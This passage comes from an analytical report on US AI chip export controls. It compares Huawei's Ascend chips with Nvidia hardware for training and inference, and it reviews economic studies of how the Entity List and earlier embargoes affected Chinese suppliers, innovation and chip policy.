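According to the leaked remarks, one Nvidia chip equals about four of Huawei's. Cunningham tested that ratio by comparing Huawei's Ascend 950DT with the GB300, Nvidia's version of the B300 for large racks. He found the ratio reasonable for inference but much too favourable to Huawei for training.

| What the laboratory needs | Ascend chips needed to match one GB300 |
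|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Raw arithmetic in the same number format | about 5 |
| Inference | 3 to 5 |
| Training a frontier model | 8 to 10 |

Inference depends on both memory and arithmetic, so its ratio falls between the ratios for those two or close to the higher one. His detailed model of the 950DT gives a ratio of about three. The ratio would be less favourable for generating answers on the 950PR, which makes up half of Huawei's output in 2026, because that chip has only a fifth of the GB300's memory bandwidth.

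For Nvidia's fivefold lead in arithmetic to become an eight- to tenfold lead in training, an Ascend cluster must do only 50% to 63% as much useful work per rated operation as an Nvidia cluster. Cunningham attributes this shortfall to communication delays, failures and the time spent recovering from them. Much of it is avoidable when chips serve separate customers, but not when they train one model together.

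The LongCat figures support a similar conclusion, if the cluster did consist of 910Bs. An H100 would have done about six times as much work as each of Meituan's chips. A 910C has two logic dies, while a 910B has one, and a B300 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. This suggests that a B300 is about seven times as fast as a 910C, which is a little below Cunningham's range, but the calculation depends on the assumption of 40% utilization for the H100.

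In inference, Huawei's disadvantage is smaller in electricity use than in the number of chips needed. Cunningham estimates that Huawei's 950DT uses about as much energy per token as Nvidia's GB300, and the 910C about three times as much. A customer using Huawei still needs more chips, racks and networking equipment.

### Whether Huawei's software is catching up

Ascend chips lose some performance in training because of CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. CANN includes compilers, which translate a program into instructions for the chip, and *kernels*, short programs that each do one operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Nvidia's customers can usually get fast, reliable kernels from Nvidia or other developers. According to 数智前线, Meituan had to write many of its own kernels and rewrite others that were not accurate enough.

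Epoch AI considers Huawei's CANN software, first released in 2018, to be years behind Nvidia's CUDA. But *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, a SemiAnalysis report (Shan and Patel, 2026), calls Huawei's software "already mature and well developed". Shan and Patel tested an Ascend 950PR and examined code that DeepSeek released for Ascend chips on 30 September, including some of DeepSeek's own kernels and support for TileLang, a programming language for writing kernels. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

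The two views are easier to reconcile if the software is mature enough for DeepSeek but not yet for everyone. DeepSeek's programmers are unusually good at making hardware run fast, and can fix problems that would stop an ordinary customer. They also publish their fixes, which makes Ascend chips easier for other companies to use. Shan and Patel describe this as a trade in which Huawei needs a leading laboratory to show that its chips work, and DeepSeek can't buy all the computing power it needs.

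This is good evidence for one part of Huang's argument, that Chinese laboratories without enough Nvidia chips will improve the software for Huawei's chips. The progress so far is mostly in inference. Epoch AI finds that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it.

### Whether less compute has meant weaker models

In April 2025, RAND's commentary predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, even though it put America's share of computing capacity at 77% and China's at 12%. It compared chips to production lines. A company with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it will make fewer units and have less room to try new designs. By this analogy, a chip shortage would affect the number of good laboratories and customers more than the quality of the best model.

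By the summer of 2026, the gap between Chinese and American models depended heavily on which Chinese model was compared. Western commentators described Kimi K3, from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot, as a frontier-class model. LongCat-2.0 was further behind. The Decoder's *Meituan's LongCat-2.0 shows China can train massive AI models without Nvidia* reports that it scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, which tests whether a model can solve problems in real software. That was slightly above OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at 58.6, but below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. According to Cunningham, third-party tests were less favorable, placing LongCat near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's lighter models, and below the leading systems. Laboratories in both countries have released newer models since then.

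A slow chip that does the same calculations as a fast one produces the same model, only later, so LongCat's lower scores don't show that Chinese chips produce worse models. But slow chips limit how many calculations a laboratory can do in a given time. Cunningham estimates that training Kimi K3 took 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice as many as LongCat, assuming Moonshot used the same amount of training text. Meituan's team, formed only in 2023, may also have had less experience.

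Repeating Kimi K3's pre-training on 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 49 days, compared with five on the same number of GB300s. A laboratory can wait 49 days for one model, but the slower chips hold back research more, because the final run may use a fifth or less of the compute used to develop a model. A rival with GB300s can test about ten ideas at full size in the time it takes to test one on the same number of Ascends.

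Cunningham thinks 50,000 to 100,000 Ascend 950s, available for most of a year, could support a whole development programme of this size. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, enough for three to six such programmes if nobody used the chips for anything else. Domestic chips could therefore keep a few Chinese laboratories near the frontier, but that would leave far fewer chips for other laboratories and for serving customers.

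#### What else could explain a small gap

Efficient design is part of the explanation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token, so its training took far less compute than its size suggests. A shortage of chips gives Chinese laboratories a strong reason to look for such savings, but American laboratories can use published methods too. Efficient design can explain how China builds good models with few chips, but not why laboratories with many more chips aren't further ahead. Those laboratories may be using much of their extra compute to run experiments and serve customers, or each additional chip may improve a model less than the one before.

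Foreign chips matter more than domestic ones for judging the controls. Cunningham finds that DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs, and Chinese companies can also rent it abroad. Their best models are therefore evidence of how much foreign compute still reaches Chinese laboratories, but only weak evidence of what Huawei's chips can do.

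A laboratory can also train its model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called *distillation*. The stronger model's developer has already done the experiments and computation behind those answers, so the laboratory can reach a similar level with fewer chips. If a Chinese laboratory does this with an American model, its results depend partly on American compute, and restricting chips does nothing to stop it. Distillation would also tend to leave the Chinese model slightly behind, because it can learn only from models that already exist, but a shortage of chips could produce the same lag. Laboratories rarely publish their training data in full, so outsiders struggle to tell how much distillation contributed to a particular model.

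DeepSeek's next large model, V5, could remove one of these uncertainties because it will reportedly be trained on Huawei chips. *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (TechNode, 2026) cites a Chinese newspaper's industry sources for the plan, and *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) says the Ascend 950 would be the main training hardware. If V5 came close to the best American models, it would be much stronger evidence for Chinese chips than V4 or LongCat, though distillation could still have helped. However, DeepSeek had similar plans for R2 and had to go back to Nvidia.

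## Whether China would have built its own chips without the controls

Chinese AI laboratories still prefer Nvidia's chips for their most important training runs, so without the controls most of them would probably have kept buying Nvidia. The Chinese government's choices are harder to guess. It was paying for chip factories long before any US restrictions, which supports Mueller's view that China had already decided to make its own chips. But it started keeping American AI chips out of the country only after the US began restricting their sale.

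### Why there is no second China to compare

To measure the effect of the controls, economists would ideally compare China with a country that had the same ambitions, subsidies and demand for AI but could still buy any chip or machine it wanted. Dugoua could do something close to this for CFC substitutes by comparing them with similar chemicals that the ozone treaty didn't cover. The October 2022 rules cover every company in China, so there is no exempt group to use for comparison.

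Comparing China before and after those rules isn't much better, because OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later and set off a worldwide rush for AI chips. Huawei would probably have sold more Ascends in the following years even if Washington had done nothing.

Most economists have therefore studied the Entity List, which restricts particular companies and leaves their competitors alone. But the US government doesn't choose those companies at random. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026), a study from the American research organisation MITRE, found that before they were listed, these companies had about five times the average revenue of others in the same industries. Researchers can compare each listed company with unlisted ones of similar size and history, but officials may have listed a company because of a promising project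 that no database records.

Listing one company also affects others. Suppose a listed company and an unlisted one each file ten patents a year. After the listing, the first files nine. The second files 11, because the first now needs a Chinese supplier and has turned to it. A study that compares the two will attribute a loss of two patents to the listing, although the companies together still file 20. Studies of this kind are therefore a poor guide to the effect on the country as a whole, though they can show what happens to listed companies.

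### Chinese chip policy before the controls

The Chinese government first made semiconductors a priority in 1956, and Chinese researchers built their first integrated circuit in 1965. By 1985 China had imported 24 second-hand production lines, but only one factory, in Wuxi, was meeting its targets. A state project of the late 1990s created Hua Hong, which lost a lot of money when the memory market slumped.

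State support became larger and steadier after that. SMIC opened in 2000, and its major shareholders later included a state-owned telecoms company and the national chip fund. The lithography company SMEE grew out of a state research programme in 2002. The chip fund was set up in 2014 with money from the finance ministry, the China Development Bank and state companies such as China Mobile and China Tobacco. In 2015, the industrial plan Made in China 2025 set a goal of 70% domestic production.

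China was far from that goal when the main controls began. In 2020, imports made up more than 83% of the value of chips sold in the country. Beijing had wanted a domestic industry for decades before the controls, but that had not been enough to produce one.

Beijing's policy at the time also did not require Chinese companies to cut themselves off from American technology. Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, measured how often Chinese and American patents cited each other from 2000 to 2021. Frequent citations in both directions mean that the two countries' inventors are building on each other's work. By this measure, the two countries' technology became steadily more integrated throughout the period. China relied on American technology more than America relied on Chinese technology, but this gap peaked around 2009 and then narrowed.

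Han and colleagues also examined China's Strategic Emerging Industries programme, which American officials described as an attempt to replace imports. Companies in the favoured sectors became more connected to American technology, and their cash flow and market value rose, but the quality of their inventions did not measurably improve. These results cover the whole economy, and chips may have been an exception. But Huawei and SMIC were also trying to become leading Chinese chip companies with the best foreign help they could buy. Before Washington restricted them, Huawei was developing Ascend chips for TSMC to make, and SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML.

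### What changed in spending and purchasing

The national chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round in 2014, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The second round was 47% larger than the first. If the third had grown by the same proportion, it would have been about 300 billion yuan; the actual round was about 15% larger. The comparison is very rough, because the second round came five months after Washington added Huawei to its Entity List and may have been partly a response to that, and because local governments and state banks also spend heavily on chips outside the fund.

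Some of the growth that followed the controls was already planned. CXMT could process about 40,000 memory wafers a month in 2020, and it planned to reach 120,000 by the end of 2022 and eventually 300,000. By 2025 it was processing more than 250,000, close to what it had planned before the US restricted high-bandwidth memory. In 2021, China had eight of the 19 new chip factories under construction worldwide. The US had restricted exports to Huawei and SMIC by then, but had not yet imposed chip controls on China as a whole.

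The controls also led Chinese companies to buy more foreign equipment while they could. According to Gregory Allen, an analyst and former US official, they bought roughly 230 immersion lithography machines from ASML between 2023 and 2025. Aishengna, the Chinese manufacturer, planned to make five in 2026. A chipmaker that fears losing its supplier has good reason to stock up on that supplier's machines, which delays its need for Chinese ones.

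Official purchasing rules changed more sharply than investment did. Before the controls, Beijing had let Nvidia take about 95% of China's AI chip market. In December 2023, it barred Intel and AMD processors from government computers, approved 18 Chinese processors instead, and told state-owned companies to switch to Chinese hardware by 2027. It later discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and rationed the H200.

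The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. But Chinese buyers switched to Chinese brands faster than Chinese factories learned to make the parts, so many of the Ascend chips behind that increase contained foreign dies and memory.

### What happened when Nvidia was allowed to sell

Washington has never completely banned AI chip sales to China. Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 there until October 2023, the H20 from 2024 until April 2025 and again later that year, and the H200 from January 2026. If the controls drive Chinese chipmaking, investment should have slowed when Chinese companies could buy American chips again.

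Chinese companies did choose Nvidia, buying about 1.5 million H20s despite the chip's weak arithmetic performance, and some of their best-known products depended on it. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) found that Tencent was using H20s for its large language model Hunyuan-Large, which they present as evidence that better software can make up for weaker chips. It also shows that a leading Chinese company would put its engineers to work on a deliberately weakened American chip even though Huawei was already selling an alternative.

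Investment did not slow, however. Aishengna opened in August 2023, while the A800 and H800 were still on sale, and the chip fund's largest round came in May 2024, while Nvidia was selling H20s. This is weak evidence for Mueller's view that Beijing would have paid for a chip industry anyway, because Beijing could not assume that the sales would last. Washington had withdrawn permission for the A800 after about a year, and it restricted chipmaking machines throughout. A government would have little reason to cut its investment if the sales might end before the next factory opened.

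#### The H200 in 2026

The H200 was a better test, because it was a much stronger chip and Beijing largely controlled whether it could enter China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reported in July that deliveries were still negligible. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but should give priority to Chinese chips for inference, where they compare best with Nvidia's.

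By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending Beijing's import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. The chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

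The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Reuters reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales for the latest quarter. Even at $17,000 a chip, well below the usual price, that would pay for only about 140,000 H200s, and earlier sales were small. Most of the chips in Hong Kong may have been stock that Nvidia or its distributors had not yet sold, or the sources may have exaggerated. Even if the true number was 140,000, Beijing was still holding back a valuable supply during a severe shortage.

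Chinese companies badly wanted Nvidia's H200 chips. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than six million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That is more than 750,000 yuan per chip, including its share of the rest of the server. Huawei's Ascend 950DT costs a third as much and has about half the H200's rated speed, so buyers seem to be paying for more than speed, probably including Nvidia's software.

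ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow, for over $35 billion at list price. That is twice Huawei's output of Ascends in 2026. The cards cost just under $12,000 each, almost the same as Huawei's 950PR. But Huawei can't supply everyone who wants an Ascend, so the orders don't prove that these companies would choose the Nvidia card if both were in stock.

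Chinese chipmakers kept expanding throughout 2026. CXMT began making a newer generation of high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei brought its next training chip forward by nine months. Huang's supporters would expect this, since so few H200s reached the mainland that Huawei hardly had to compete with them. The year did not settle the question. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) notes that Nvidia announced the halt a day after Washington issued new export rules and within days of Huang's resignation. The rules, the resignation or Beijing's refusal to let the chips in might have contributed to the halt.

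#### Why Beijing protects the market now

Without the controls, Chinese companies would surely have kept buying from Nvidia as long as Beijing let them. So the question is whether Beijing would have stopped them.

Beijing could have kept out Nvidia's chips before 2022 but didn't. One explanation is that the controls changed its mind by showing how easily Washington could cut off the supply. Another is that Beijing was waiting for a Chinese chip worth protecting. Keeping out Nvidia in 2020 would have crippled Chinese AI companies to help Huawei, which had just lost its manufacturer, whereas by 2026 Huawei could make 1.5 million Ascend chips a year. Both explanations fit the dates, and they overlap, because Huawei improved its Ascends partly with money and attention that it might not have had if its customers could still buy Nvidia's H100.

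### What economists have found about listed companies

Studies of the Entity List consistently find that listed companies replace American suppliers with Chinese ones. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, used a database of companies' suppliers and customers to follow Chinese companies from three years before the US restricted them to three years after. It compared them with companies that the US had not restricted, or had not restricted yet. All the companies had American suppliers at the start. The ranges below come from two versions of the calculation.

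| Outcome | Estimated change after listing |
|---|---|
| Relationships ended with American suppliers | 70% to 76% more |
| New relationships with Chinese suppliers | 49% to 60% more |
| Chinese share of all suppliers | up 34% to 35% |
| American share of all suppliers | down 25% to 28% |
| Revenue of suppliers based in countries allied with the United States | up 14% to 17% |

The total number of suppliers hardly changed, so the companies seem to have replaced those they lost. They also bought more from foreign suppliers that the American rules did not yet cover, and Crosignani and colleagues give ASML as an example. But the study counts relationships regardless of what each supplier provides, so losing TSMC and gaining a maker of circuit boards would leave the total unchanged. The Chinese half of the study is also small, with only 211 yearly observations of listed companies from many industries.

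The American suppliers did not recover as well. Their revenue fell by 8.6%, and they found no new customers at home or in allied countries to replace the Chinese ones. Together they lost about $130 billion in market value. Huang often argues that lost Chinese sales weaken American companies, and these figures support that claim, although the suppliers did not significantly cut their capital investment.

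Finding new suppliers apparently did not make up for the damage listing did to the Chinese companies. Albertson and colleagues estimate that it cut their revenue by 58%, their employment by a third and their assets by 36%. It did not significantly affect their solvency, so they shrank but mostly survived. The study covers only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese companies on the list, because the others lacked sufficient financial records. It also can't distinguish a company that collapsed from one that moved its business to a new affiliate. The average company in the sample had about 640 employees before listing, whereas Huawei and SMIC are far larger and the state would do much more to save them.

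#### Whether listing increases or reduces innovation

Studies differ on whether companies innovate more after being listed. *Technological Decoupling?*, a 2024 World Bank study by Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, matched listed companies with unlisted ones in the same sector that had similar patent records. After listing, patent applications fell by 9.9% relative to the comparison companies, or by 14.0% when frequently cited patents counted for more. The whole decline came from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. But Albertson and colleagues cite four other studies that found more patenting or research spending after listing.

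Cao and colleagues' results may explain part of the disagreement. A company that has lost its American research partners will probably invent less, at least for a while, whereas one that never had any loses only its suppliers and may do more of its own research as a result. The companies with the most valuable patents for their industry also lost less than others. Huawei, with its huge research budget, presumably belongs in that group. Cao and colleagues' main estimates cover companies listed between 2013 and 2019, so they provide almost no evidence about the general chip rules.

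The effects also differ along the supply chain. In the World Bank study, patenting rose modestly in "upstream" fields, whose technology the restricted fields build on, and fell in "downstream" fields, which use the restricted technology. Han and colleagues likewise found that listed companies and those downstream became less profitable and less inventive, while upstream companies became more productive and did more original research.

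In the chip industry, the upstream companies make lithography machines, materials and design software, and the downstream ones include AI laboratories. If chips follow this pattern, the controls would have encouraged SMIC's suppliers and hindered DeepSeek. This agrees with what has happened to both, but the researchers defined upstream and downstream by patent citations across the economy and did not study chips separately.

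Restrictions can also reduce the foreign research that reaches China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American applicants filed 12% to 40% fewer patents in China in restricted fields than they would have without the restrictions. Chinese engineers can still read the patents these applicants file in the United States, so the decline is more a sign that American companies expect to do less business in China. If they do less business there, their engineers will also pass on less know-how to Chinese customers.

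### Two earlier embargoes

A better comparison comes from a narrower American restriction, imposed in 2007 on exports to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, compared Chinese companies that imported these goods with companies that imported goods the rule narrowly left out. The two kinds of goods were much alike, so the comparison comes closer to Dugoua's than a study of hand-picked companies can.

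Chinese companies affected by the 2007 rule sharply cut their imports of the restricted goods. Their research spending rose by 49.1%, their patenting by 41.3% and their number of active inventors by 30.4%. Patents in technologies related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1%, and other patents rose by 41.6%. This is strong evidence that Chinese companies respond to an American restriction by doing more research, as the theory of induced innovation predicts.

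It is weaker evidence about AI chips. The 2007 rule let approved Chinese companies keep buying without a licence, and it was not part of a wider effort to stop China from getting the equipment to make replacements. A company that couldn't import a component could hire engineers to develop its own. SMIC can hire engineers too, but they have to work without EUV machines. In addition, research spending and patents measure effort more than results.

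In the other case, China imposed the restriction, limiting rare earth exports in 2010 during a dispute with Japan over the Senkaku Islands. Albertson and colleagues cite research that found innovation and exports surged outside China in the industries that use rare earths most. Those industries could redesign their products to need less of the material or look for it elsewhere, and nobody was trying to deny them mining equipment. An AI laboratory can also use chips more efficiently, but it tends to use the freed computing capacity to train a larger model.

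Beijing still had leverage over Washington when it restricted rare earths again in 2025, because fifteen years and a surge of innovation had not ended the dependence on Chinese supply. Foreign companies could buy from China again after the first dispute passed, so they had less reason to pay for a complete alternative supply. Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to lose customers to Nvidia in the same way, because Beijing now discourages those customers from going back.

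### Which parts of the industry China would have anyway

Without the controls, China would almost certainly still have AI chips of its own design, because Huawei was developing them before the US restricted it. Those chips would probably be much better than today's Ascends. TSMC was already making Huawei's phone chips on a 5-nanometre process in 2020. With continued access, Huawei could now be selling accelerators made on the same processes as Nvidia's, with South Korean memory. They would be stronger competitors to Nvidia's chips than the Ascend 950, but China would depend on foreign factories to make them.

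Chinese memory production would also have grown without the controls, since CXMT has roughly followed its earlier plans. But CXMT's low yields would have made it hard to compete in high-bandwidth memory if SK Hynix could sell freely to Chinese customers. SMIC would probably have its EUV machine and a denser process than N+3, but it might have fewer customers for that process, because Huawei would have had little reason to leave TSMC.

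Chinese lithography would probably be furthest behind where it is now, because SMIC could still count on buying from ASML.

The loss to Chinese AI laboratories is easier to estimate. Before the controls, China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue. The same share of the computing power Nvidia will produce in 2026 would be about five million H100-equivalents, five or six times what Huawei is expected to make. Chinese companies recover some of that by renting chips abroad, and Beijing might eventually have limited their purchases even without the controls. But Huawei would still have to increase its output several times over to replace the chips that Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.
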